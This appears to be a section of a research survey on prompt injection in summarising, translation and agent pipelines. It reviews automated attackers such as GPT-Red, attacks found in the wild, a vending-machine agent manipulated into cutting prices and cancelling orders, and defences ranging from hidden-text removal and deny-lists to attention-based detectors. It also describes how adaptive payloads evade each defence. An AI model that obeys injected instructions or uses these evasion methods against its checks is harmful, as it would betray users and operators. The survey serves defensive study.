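The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the contestants attempted, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because the search ran only once, while a scenario counted as a success for them if any one of up to several hundred people succeeded. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them. Two others who tried them all did worse than the search.

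The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power that would take. *AutoDojo* (2026) aims to make such tests more realistic and easier to run. Of the ten defences it covers, five kept the success rate of fixed payloads near zero on an agent built on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive payloads regained success against four of those five. The paper also reports that some defences provided protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

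Coding assistants have also raised success rates against published defences. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed a method that succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The new method requires full access to the model's internals.

The advantage human attackers had in 2025 seems to have shrunk or disappeared. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, payloads from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, while automated agents still find payloads that work on Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison favours the agents, because they could adapt their payloads to the new model, while the contestants wrote theirs for older ones.

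### How AI companies use automated attackers

Developers use the same methods to find weaknesses before outsiders do, then train their models on the payloads that worked. *PIPETTE* describes doing both as common practice in the industry.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used a language model to write prompt injections against its browser agent. OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning and let it test each payload in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the payload before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage over them. The company then trained the agent to ignore the attacks it had found and released the new version to all Atlas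 users. It still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger effort at OpenAI. They trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. Because the defenders became harder to beat gradually, the attacker was less likely to run out of successes to learn from. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, but with several defenders it learned to look for each one's weaknesses.

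GPT-Red works under limits meant to resemble a real attacker's. It can change only one piece of outside content or a few unprivileged files, and can query the target only a limited number of times. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is about to alter. Sometimes it also gets a full record of what the target did, which few real attackers would have. Training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which makes it the largest safety training run any company has documented.

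Wallace and colleagues compared attackers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single payload without querying the target, and did better when it could test its attempts. GPT-Red did best. They add that this does not make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries.

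OpenAI used GPT-Red's payloads to train GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. Part of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, because the same attacker produced both the training material and the test attacks. The competition's human-written payloads are a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. On the hardest material that the researchers had kept out of training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

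Less is public about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its report, Google DeepMind describes using automated attackers to measure resistance, and concludes that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Wallace and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anthropic as another example of using reinforcement learning to train models to resist attacks.

Companies and academics mostly keep their attacking models and code private because they fear misuse. The Google DeepMind researchers found only one public adaptive attacker they could run, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Criminals therefore can't simply download the strongest tools, but they can give a capable general-purpose model similar instructions.

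### Whether criminals use generated payloads

Someone attacking a company's content pipeline usually gets little feedback. A job candidate, for example, never sees the recruiter's summary and learns only whether an interview follows. But the candidate can build a rough copy of the pipeline with a public model and practise on that. An OpenAI test showed that practising on a copy can work. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

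An attacker who guesses the wrong model loses some of the benefit of practising, because payloads that work on one model do not always work on another. Some payloads that an early version of GPT-Red found for one model failed on others. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contestants' payloads on models that had not been part of the contest, 47% worked on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5.

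Criminals have used prompt injection in phishing emails, which Barracuda found in October 2026. There is little evidence on whether language models wrote the criminals' payloads, and Barracuda's findings, as reported, do not establish who or what wrote the hidden text in those emails.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports the largest search of a single platform. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for hidden text aimed at AI agents, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project first, which a person could have done as easily as a model. One account had posted the same bait in eleven of its own repositories, which suggests copying rather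 than generating variants. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, most of them attempts to disrupt AI tools or keep them away from content. Google searched an archive of public web pages and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of these were simple, and Google saw no sign that attackers were using published research methods at scale.

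Google found one elaborate injection, meant to make AI assistants promote a business, that was "seemingly generated by an automated SEO suite" (software for raising a website's search ranking). This is the most direct evidence of automatically generated payloads outside research, but it concerns marketing rather than crime, and Google inferred the origin from the text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Shared templates show that someone is distributing payloads, but a person may have written the templates.

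These searches could easily miss generated payloads. Google began by looking for well-known phrases, and a language model can express the same instruction without using any of them. Nakibly and Babo searched for concealed payloads instead of particular wording, so their count leaves out those in plain view. Neither search covered private email or uploaded documents, where most attacks on a summarising or translating pipeline would arrive.

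## Checking, cleaning and marking text by fixed rules

A language model can reword a payload in seconds, but rewording does not change how a document stores or displays the text. Generating variants therefore helps an attacker little against a rule that removes invisible text, such as white letters on a white background, but a great deal against a list of forbidden phrases. Fixed rules mostly take little computing power. They always give the same result on the same input, so an operator can work out in advance much of what they will miss.

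### Limits on file type and length

A pipeline that accepts only plain text rules out white letters and text placed off the page, because a plain text file has no colours or layout. Accepted files go on to the next stage unchanged. The rule is hard to keep, since job candidates send PDFs and law firms send scans.

Length limits do little against payloads, which can be very short. InjecAgent is a public set of attacks that hide instructions in the results an agent's tools return. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) puts the median length of those doctored results at about 20 tokens. A limit low enough to exclude them would also exclude nearly every real document.

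### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters, such as those that set the direction of text or join neighbouring letters. It also includes letters that look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". An attacker can hide instructions in invisible characters, or use look-alike letters to get a forbidden phrase past a filter that compares spellings.

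*Normalisation* converts such text to a standard form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, replaces look-alike letters, converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones, strips accents, deletes Unicode's invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces, in that order. Unicode treats look-alikes as different letters, so its standard conversions don't change them and replacing them requires a separate table.

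That system only classifies text, so it can tolerate some damage to the text, but a translation pipeline needs the text intact. Stripping accents turns the German *schön* (beautiful) into *schon* (already), and a table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would corrupt a Russian document. Graves (*Reverse CAPTCHA*, 2026) warns that deleting every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and emoji, and recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use.

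An operator can avoid most of this damage by normalising a copy of the text for the filter to check and making fewer changes to the text the model reads. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and normalised versions, raising an alert if the raw version contains invisible characters, and logging what was removed. It also advises that the filter and the model handle these characters in the same way. Otherwise the filter checks a different text from the one the model reads.

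*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, describes a gentler cleaner that keeps all the visible words. It replaces control characters with a visible symbol and removes direction overrides and a short list of zero-width characters. It also breaks up markers that could close a quoted block early, and labels any line that begins with a role name such as "system:" as quoted content. An interview transcript with a speaker called "User" would therefore pick up stray labels. The paper doesn't claim complete protection, and the list of characters to remove omits one of the two families of invisible characters that Graves tested.

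Fully invisible instructions seem to pose little danger to a pipeline that only summarises. Graves gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions containing an instruction encoded entirely in invisible characters. Without tools or a hint about the encoding, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. Compliance reached 98–100% in the most susceptible combinations, but only when the model could run code and the prompt explained how to decode the message.

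### Keeping only the text a reader would see

In a test run in September and published in October in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put up a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the subscription price as £52 a year. He planted six instructions for AI assistants in the page, five of them concealed and one written as a visible note. One of the six was to say that the subscription was free.

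Saxton's system extracted the text from the page's code and ignored its styling. This dropped two of the instructions and passed four to the model. The last column of the table shows what would remain if the software also removed everything a reader cannot see, which he did not test.

| Where the instruction was | After ordinary extraction | After removing unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the page's code | Gone | Gone |
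| Description attached to an image | Gone | Gone |
| Block hidden by the page's styling | Present | Gone |
| White text on a white background | Present | Gone |
| Element one pixel in size | Present | Gone |
| Visible note to AI assistants | Present | Present |

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways. Each time, the model gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He does not rely on this result, because the next page will use different words.

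Removing unseen text also removes some legitimate content. Image descriptions exist for blind readers and may contain the only text version of a chart. Many web pages hide the answers to common questions until the reader clicks on a question.

Software can check which text on a web page is visible by loading the page in a real browser. Khodayari and colleagues did this in their survey of injections on the web. They waited 30 seconds for each page to load, then checked whether the injected text was too small to read, too close in colour to its background, cut off, or covered by something else.

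Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much such cleaning helps. They built 6,200 pages styled as social media posts and had several open language models answer questions from them. The table shows attack success rates by hiding place.

| Hiding place | No defence | Removing hidden HTML | Unicode normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34% | 12% | 33% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30% | 10% | 29% |
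| Image descriptions | 28% | 11% | 27% |
| Labels for screen readers | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Zero-width characters | 23% | 23% | 8% |

Removing hidden HTML and normalising text each worked on the hiding places they were designed for and did almost nothing elsewhere, so an operator needs both. With both measures and a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite the page, the average success rate of attacks fell from 24.9% to 4.7%. Removing hidden HTML added about 3% to the running time, and normalisation added less than 0.5%. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about 2 percentage points.

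Guo and Wei's 23% for zero-width characters is far above Graves's 1.1%. They probably left the letters in their payloads readable and added the invisible characters as a disguise, whereas Graves's models had to decode the whole message.

Guo and Wei also tried adaptive payloads on real web pages. The success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% with hidden HTML removed, and by a similar proportion, from 22.7% to 28.9%, without any defence. The new payloads therefore seem to have been more persuasive in general rather than better at getting past the cleaning.

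### Comparing the page with the extracted text

PDFs are harder to clean. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge. The PDF's text layer, which software reads and people don't see, contained a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation) and notes addressed to AI, including a request to name its provider.

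Howard gave the file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a worked answer sheet. Neither obeyed the notes, but both solved the sixth problem and remarked that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither added a problem when given a clean version of the quiz. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the test gives no failure rate, but it does show that a model can resist text that reads like an attack and still accept ordinary content that doesn't belong. A list of suspicious phrases would not catch the equation, because it contains none.

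Rules that look for hidden text would catch the equation but miss other mismatches between a PDF's page and its extracted text. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 kinds of mismatch, only 11 of which hide text. For example, a PDF can declare replacement text for a passage to help people who use screen readers, and some software extracts the replacement instead of the printed words. A hidden-text filter would find nothing to delete, because nothing on the page is hidden. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was exposed to at least 12 of the 25. One extraction tool advertised protection against injected text but stopped only some of the hidden-text methods.

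Software can find hidden text without a list of every trick for hiding it. It draws the page as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden, whatever method the attacker used. The software can report the difference, or discard the extracted text and give the model only the OCR output.

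Murray (2025) built *PhantomLint*, a tool that reports the difference. To save time, it first looks for passages that resemble ten suspicious phrases, and applies OCR only to those. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents Murray had collected, including CVs and research papers. The test was easy, however, because he had found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the tool's list. The tool would probably miss Howard's sixth problem, because the first step would not select it.

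PhantomLint also raised three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. OCR errors, including misread letters from other alphabets, caused the false alarms. The organisers had earlier reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none, either because the authors had removed them or because the tool missed them. OCR errors matter more if the pipeline passes the OCR text to the model, because a misread name or amount then ends up in the summary or translation.

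The main drawback is the time these checks take. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper. Liu and Ming's baseline, which applied OCR to whole academic papers, took over 20 seconds each. They also wrote a scanner that takes under 0.3 seconds to check a PDF's structure for features that could cause a mismatch. It flagged the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 flagged papers they examined by hand were harmless. Such a scanner is useful for choosing which files need the slower comparison, but by itself it would reject too many harmless papers.

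Cost may also explain why one commercial service resisted attacks in shorter documents but not in longer ones. The web version of Google's Gemini 3 resisted all 25 methods in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, apparently because it read the pages as images. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked, and the service didn't tell users that anything had changed. A page limit can therefore be useful if the operator sets it at a length that the software always reads as images.

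None of this helps against a visible payload, because the extracted text then matches the page. Murray's tool ignores such payloads by design, and it flagged none of six real documents with visible prompts. A visible instruction on page 40 of a contract may go unnoticed, because people use summarisers to avoid reading that far. Of the attacks that still succeeded after Guo and Wei's defences, 49% used visible instructions.

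### Lists of forbidden phrases

The pipeline can check the text against a *deny-list* of phrases common in known attacks. If it finds one, it rejects the document or deletes the phrase. Munirathinam tested 26 sets of such patterns on public collections of attacks. The patterns came from prompt-shield, an open-source filter he develops.

| Attack set | Attacks | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (sample from the email contest) | 1,000 | 97.8% |
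| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 85.2% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak | 5,968 | 55.2% |
| deepset | 60 | 1.7% |

The filter caught 978 of the 1,000 contest emails and only one of the 60 deepset attacks. The emails mostly contained direct commands to override earlier instructions, which the patterns target, while the deepset attacks were mostly paraphrases. The filter caught none of the attacks in one Garak group, which request toxic text through an ordinary-looking task. Munirathinam considers that group outside the scope of an input filter.

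Across InjecAgent, Open-Prompt-Injection and Garak, the patterns caught about 92% of attacks with an explicit override and about 99% of attempts to steal data, which tend to contain web addresses or account details. They caught about 37% of subtler injections that looked like legitimate requests. A payload that slants a summary can be even subtler. The hidden text in Gibney's invoice email replaced a date and an amount, and a filter can't block all dates and amounts because ordinary invoices contain them too.

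False alarms also varied widely. The patterns flagged 3 of 339 harmless texts chosen for their attack-like vocabulary, but 56 of 176 harmless requests to agents. In a content pipeline, a news article about prompt injection or a court ruling that quotes a payload could set off the same patterns. If the filter deleted the quoted payload, the translated ruling would be missing that evidence.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre distrusts deny-lists because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Munirathinam tried to improve the filter by adding a detector that recognises synonyms. The number of deepset attacks caught rose from 1 to 14 of 60, but false alarms on the 339 harmless texts also rose, from 3 to 13. He then took 20 attacks, of which the new detector had caught 19, and rewrote them with synonyms missing from its list. It caught none of the rewritten attacks.

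Of the rules in this section, deny-lists lose the most effectiveness when attackers use language models. A person needs some effort to write twenty careful rewordings of an injection, but a model can write hundreds and test them beforehand against any filter whose code is public. The defender has to add phrases to the list one at a time, and each addition can cause more false alarms.

Deny-lists still have some value against attackers who don't reword their payloads. In Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs, deleting suspicious phrases made the most effective payload much less successful. A deny-list costs almost nothing to run, so an operator can reasonably use one to catch copied payloads, as long as nobody assumes that a document that passes is safe.

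### Marking text as untrusted

The rules described so far remove or reject text. *Spotlighting* keeps all of it but changes its appearance so that the model can tell the document from the operator's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, Microsoft, 2024) tested three versions. In each, the operator's prompt explains the marking and forbids the model to obey anything in the marked text.

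*Delimiting* puts special symbols before and after the document. *Datamarking* puts a symbol between the words, so that "ten years of experience" becomes "ten^years^of^experience". *Encoding* converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes the document as it works.

The researchers put payloads in 1,000 artificial documents and had OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier process them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a written warning alone made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. The payloads told the model to reply with a single keyword, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it completely took over the answer, so they did not measure how well these methods stop payloads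 that slant a summary.

Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on ordinary language tasks, but it can be unsuitable for documents such as computer code. Encoding greatly reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores because the model made decoding mistakes, while GPT-4 performed well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues did not test translation, where a decoding mistake could change a name or a figure without making the sentence look wrong.

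They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns which symbols the operator uses can imitate them. They suggest a new random marker for every document. If the marker has k characters, each drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 30, the chance is about 1 in 24 million.

However, an attacker may not need to guess the marker. In their study of adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed payloads succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but payloads that a language model revised in response to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human contestants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Much the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defences,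 which suggests that the marking did little to change how the model treated a persuasive request.

The version described used delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had already advised against, and it protected agents with tools rather than summarisers. Datamarking and encoding might work better, but Hines and colleagues tested them only with fixed payloads.

Marking also has a theoretical limit. A summariser has to read the marked document, so the marking must preserve the original text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any such marking, and any way a model might react to unmarked text, some possible model reacts the same way to the marked text. A model that never obeys marked text would be safe, but the marking can't guarantee that a given model behaves like that, so the operator has to test the model and retest it after each update.

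Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting as one of several layers of defence and offers it to developers in Prompt Shields. Datamarking adds little enough overhead to be worth including in a summarising pipeline, and it does not depend on recognising the payload's wording. The marked text still contains the whole payload, so any protection depends on the model ignoring it.

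## Detectors that block suspicious text

A detector can stop a payload before the main model acts on it. It computes a score for each document, with higher scores meaning that an injection is more likely, and compares the score with a threshold. The pipeline then rejects any document above the threshold or holds it for a person to check. (Some pipelines delete only the flagged passages.)

### How detectors reach a verdict

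Many detectors are small classifiers. Developers train a language model with one or two hundred million parameters to tell known injections from harmless text. Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and the academic PIGuard all work this way. They read only the text, so an operator can put them in front of any main model. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, measured response times under 10 milliseconds for such classifiers. Asking a general-purpose language model instead whether a text contains an injection took over a second in the same test.

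A *perplexity filter* measures how predictable a text is. If a language model, reading in order, gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if the language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20. Some attacks use token strings optimised by a program. These often look like gibberish and have a very high perplexity, so the filter can reject them. A payload written by a language model is fluent and has an ordinary perplexity. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It classified 60–79% of texts correctly when the payloads were optimised strings, but only 40–45% when they were simple written instructions, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

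In *known-answer detection*, the software asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the reply lacks the word, the document has probably diverted the model, so the software flags it. This works only if injections easily divert the checking model. DataSentinel, a 2025 version, therefore fine-tunes that model to be more sensitive to injections while keeping false alarms low.

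Other detectors look inside the main model as it reads. A language model contains hundreds of *attention heads*, components that each spread a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens to determine how much each one influences the next step. Attention Tracker, also from 2025, measures how much of this weight falls on the operator's instruction and how much on the document. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score for one head as:

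focus = weight on instruction / (weight on instruction + weight on document)

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the recruiter's instruction and 0.2 on a clean CV. Its focus is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. If a payload reverses the two weights, the focus falls to 0.25. Attention Tracker uses example texts to find the heads whose focus drops most clearly under attack. It then averages the focus of those heads for each new document and flags the document if the average is too low.

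Such a detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use one. It can also take a lot of memory. In Kawasaki and Lee's test, it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, although they expect a better implementation to need less.

### Results for translation and summaries

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, compared several detectors on four tasks, including translating news text into Chinese and summarising news articles. For each task, they tested the detectors on 500 clean texts and 500 injected ones. The table gives the false positive rate and the *miss rate*, the share of injected texts that the detector labels clean. The last three detectors in the table depend on the main model, here Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

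| Detector | Translation: false positives | Translation: misses | Summaries: false positives | Summaries: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.8% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Protect AI | 0.8% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 65.6% |
| Separate language model | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Known-answer check | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BASIS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

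Prompt Guard caught every injection but also flagged nearly three quarters of the clean texts for translation. Protect AI flagged few clean texts but missed about two thirds of the injected news articles. Qin and colleagues suggest that injected instructions are harder to detect in longer texts, which matches what Zhang and colleagues found with whole CVs.

The known-answer check could not detect payloads with Qwen3-8B, because the model repeated the secret word whether or not the text contained one. With Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that is easier to divert, the check flagged 1.8% of the clean articles and missed 1.6% of the injected ones.

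BASIS, the researchers' own detector, uses the same ratio of attention as Attention Tracker but learns how much weight to give each head. Its perfect scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect varied attacks, because all the payloads came from a few fixed templates, which demanded a set phrase as the whole output and ended with the same sentence. None was designed to slant a summary. A detector trained on one type of payload did recognise the others, but the shared ending may have made this easier.

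Attention Tracker also did worse in other researchers' tests. Chen and colleagues tried it on seven tasks, including summarising, and it flagged 38.6% of the clean texts. Kawasaki and Lee measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random injected text as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, it scored 0.97 on short texts, 0.89 on emails from the LLMail-Inject contest and only 0.57 on long outputs from agents' tools. They tested only 51 long outputs, but a summarising pipeline also handles long documents, so an operator should test for this weakness.

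### Detectors that catch the attacks that would have failed

A detector can have a good overall score and still miss the most dangerous payloads. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested detectors that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks against each of two open models. Many of the attacks targeted summarising. The paper scored each detector separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. The table gives the AUROC scores for two of the detectors. PIShield learns to recognise injected text from the model's internal activity.

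| Detector and main model | Successful attacks | Resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen3.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield was best at detecting attacks that would have failed anyway. The researchers suggest that when a payload is blatant, the detector flags it and the model doesn't follow it. A subtler payload can get past both. Attention Tracker did better on successful attacks, probably because it measures how strongly the document influences the answer. The test covered two fairly small models, and the researchers had to adapt some detectors to a common format, so these gaps may be larger or smaller on other systems.

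When a filter blocks an injection that the model would have resisted, the user loses the whole document unnecessarily. Qin and colleagues measure how often this happens as the share of resisted injections that the filter rejects. They also measure the share of all attacks that get past the filter and succeed. To reduce unnecessary blocking, BASIS uses one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will obey it, and rejects the text only if both flag it.

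The next table shows results for Qwen3-32B, a larger model, with the most protective prompt tested. That prompt wraps the text in tags, repeats the task afterwards and includes a warning to ignore instructions in the text.

| Filter | Translation: resisted injections blocked | Translation: attacks that succeed | Summaries: resisted injections blocked | Summaries: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
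| None | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Protect AI | 77.7% | 10.0% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Separate language model | 93.9% | 2.2% | 79.5% | 2.8% |
| Attention Tracker | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| BASIS, both probes | 38.4% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

For summaries, BASIS did better than Protect AI on both measures. For translation, it let the same share of attacks through and blocked about half as many documents unnecessarily. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on the pipeline. A recruiter may be happy to reject any CV with a hidden command, but a court that needs a filing translated can't discard it just because someone added one.

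The prompt also mattered. With a basic prompt and no filter, 499 of the 500 attacks on summaries succeeded, compared with 31 under the protective prompt.

### Why most alarms can be false

Payloads may be much rarer than in the earlier CV example, where about half of the alarms were false. In an illustrative pipeline, ten of one million documents contain a payload. A detector that catches 90% of injected documents and has a 1% false positive rate would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 clean documents. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 330 hours to find the nine payloads.

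In general, if b is the share of documents with a payload, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million documents.

The result depends heavily on how common payloads are. If one document in 1,000 contained a payload, the same detector would catch 900 payloads and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. One in 1,000 is about the upper limit for explicit hidden instructions in the CVs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

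The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more payloads. The next table continues the example of ten payloads in a million documents, again with illustrative rates.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Payloads caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | about 1,000 |
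| High | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | about 100 |

Developers can choose a threshold by running the detector on clean texts and picking a score that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. AEGIS, the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, sets such a threshold at several layers of the main model and can then let the layers vote. Suppose each of seven layers wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. If their errors were independent, at least four layers would wrongly flag the same clean text in only about 0.3% of cases. But the layers process the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less than this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the error rate may be optimistic for this reason.

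Published tests are usually too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough for a large pipeline. BASIS raised no false alarms on 500 clean texts per task with Qwen3-8B. At 95% confidence, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million clean documents.

### How much harmless text detectors block

Chen and colleagues ran AEGIS and ten other detectors on 700 clean texts from seven tasks and on several kinds of attack. The table shows some of the results. The last column covers the simplest attack, an undisguised instruction added to the text.

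| Detector | False positives | Simplest attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (2023 version) | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| InjecGuard, the predecessor of PIGuard | 2.4% | 77.5% |
| AEGIS | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Attention Tracker | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| Known-answer check | 49.9% | 9.7% |
| Separate language model | 60.5% | 47.8% |
| Perplexity filter (Vicuna-7B) | 71.0% | 34.0% |
| PIShield | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 92.6% | 0.0% |

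Most of the detectors either blocked a large share of the harmless text or missed most of the attacks. InjecGuard missed only about 1% of attacks containing a command to ignore earlier instructions, so it may have learned to recognise that kind of wording, much as a deny-list does.

AEGIS did well on both measures, but its designers ran the test and had calibrated AEGIS partly on examples of the simplest attack. At its measured false-positive rate of 2.9%, it would still flag about 29,000 of every million clean documents.

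Results for the same detector also vary widely between tests. The detector that asks a separate language model flagged 60.5% of clean texts here but almost none in the BASIS test. The two tests used different texts and set-ups, so an operator has to measure the false positive rate on the pipeline's own documents rather than rely on a published one.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Nasr and colleagues included four of these classifiers in their adaptive tests of 12 defences. After each attempt, the attacking model received the detector's verdict and confidence score and used them to revise the payload. An outsider would rarely see the confidence score of a company's detector, but anyone can download an open-source detector and see its scores. The table shows the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

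| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed payloads that succeed | Adaptive payloads that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors would protect even this well if operators tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. A later version of Prompt Guard than the one that flagged so many clean texts hardly affected ordinary work, but it stopped few attacks of either kind.

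Many of the successful payloads looked like routine workplace notes and did not openly tell the model to disregard the user. A classifier that sees only the text can't easily distinguish them from real notes, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many harmless notes. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

The results also depended on the main model. On GPT-5 Mini, Model Armor cut the success rate of adaptive payloads from 75% to 56%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. All these figures come from agents with tools, not from summarisers.

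DataSentinel also failed, although its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave the main model one task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. They then trained an attacker to make it do another, such as sorting spam, without failing the secret-word check. The payloads passed the check every time, and the redirected model scored over 80% on the attacker's task, about as well as with no defence. In the printed example, the payload redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, so the checking model could still repeat its secret word while the main model did the attacker's task.

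Simpler changes can also defeat classifiers. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) changed characters or words in 476 known injections and counted how often each detector labelled the result as harmless.

| Detector | Evaded by character changes | Evaded by word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
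| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 72% | 63% |
| Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |

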